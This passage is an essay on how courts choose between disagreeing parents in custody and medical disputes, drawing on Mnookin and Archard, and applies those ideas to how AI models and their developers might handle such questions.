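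The same rights don't help a court choose between parents A and B, because both parents have them. The court can't defer to the parents when they want different things. Mnookin looked for a rule that would choose between two such parents and found none he thought worth keeping.

### Protecting a child and settling a dispute

Mnookin's distinction between child protection and private disputes helps to match these methods to cases. In child protection, the state proposes to override a family, so a minimum standard fits best. Mnookin wanted officials to remove a child only if there was "immediate and substantial danger" and no reasonable way to protect the child at home. Drawing lots would be indefensible because the state has to justify removal, and a random result can't justify it. Deferring to the parents would leave the child unprotected when they are the source of the danger.

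In a private dispute between two fit parents, both options already meet the minimum standard, and neither result expands the state's power over the family. An agreement between the parents is the natural first choice. If they can't reach one, the court can apply a public rule such as the approximation rule, or draw lots if the rule favors neither parent.

It is harder to decide whether a harm threshold should apply to medical disputes. Its supporters compare these disputes to child protection, where English law already requires "significant harm" before a court can put a child into care. Archard and colleagues reject the comparison. A care order can change a family's life for years, whereas parents who disagree with a doctor have usually sought help for their child, and a ruling against them covers one treatment. This is a good reason to let courts intervene more readily in medical disputes,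 but it doesn't show that a court will know which treatment is best.

An AI model can face both kinds of case in one conversation. If a parent says the child comes back from the other home with unexplained bruises, the model should treat this as a question of protection and say plainly that someone needs to check that the child is safe. If the same parent asks whether a bond matters more than a stable home, the model has no comparable reason to decide for them.

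### Leaving the choice to the user

Developers have published rules for questions on which people disagree. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to describe significant viewpoints fairly and not to steer users towards one of them. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions and discourages Claude from volunteering opinions on divisive issues. Neither company wants false balance where the facts are clear. Both sets of neutrality rules mainly address public controversies, and a couple's decision about their own child is more personal. On personal matters, Anthropic also wants Claude to give frank advice while respecting people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make.

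A good reply to parents A and B would explain what the child stands to gain and lose in each home and let the parents weigh these themselves. A reward model can score the reply on whether the facts are right and whether each parent would recognise the case made for their home. The developer should apply the minimum standard first, because a reward for presenting both sides in every case would teach the model to do so even when one home is violent.

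Even a balanced reply can influence the choice through its wording and order, so the developer should swap the order of the two homes and check whether readers' choices change.

Deference is easiest to defend when users decide about their own lives. English law lets adult patients choose among reasonable treatments according to their own values, whatever their doctors prefer. Archard and colleagues point out that this freedom doesn't cover choices about someone else's life, and a child is neither the parent's property nor an extension of the parent.

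A seven-year-old can say which home feels happier but can't take responsibility for the decision, so a model that leaves the choice to "the family" leaves it to the adults, and often to only one of them. If parent A alone asks for help with a plan that gives parent B two nights a fortnight, deferring to the user means siding with parent A. The model can still help write the plan, but it should ask what the child has said, point out what the child would lose by spending so little time at parent B's home, and make clear that parent B hasn't agreed.
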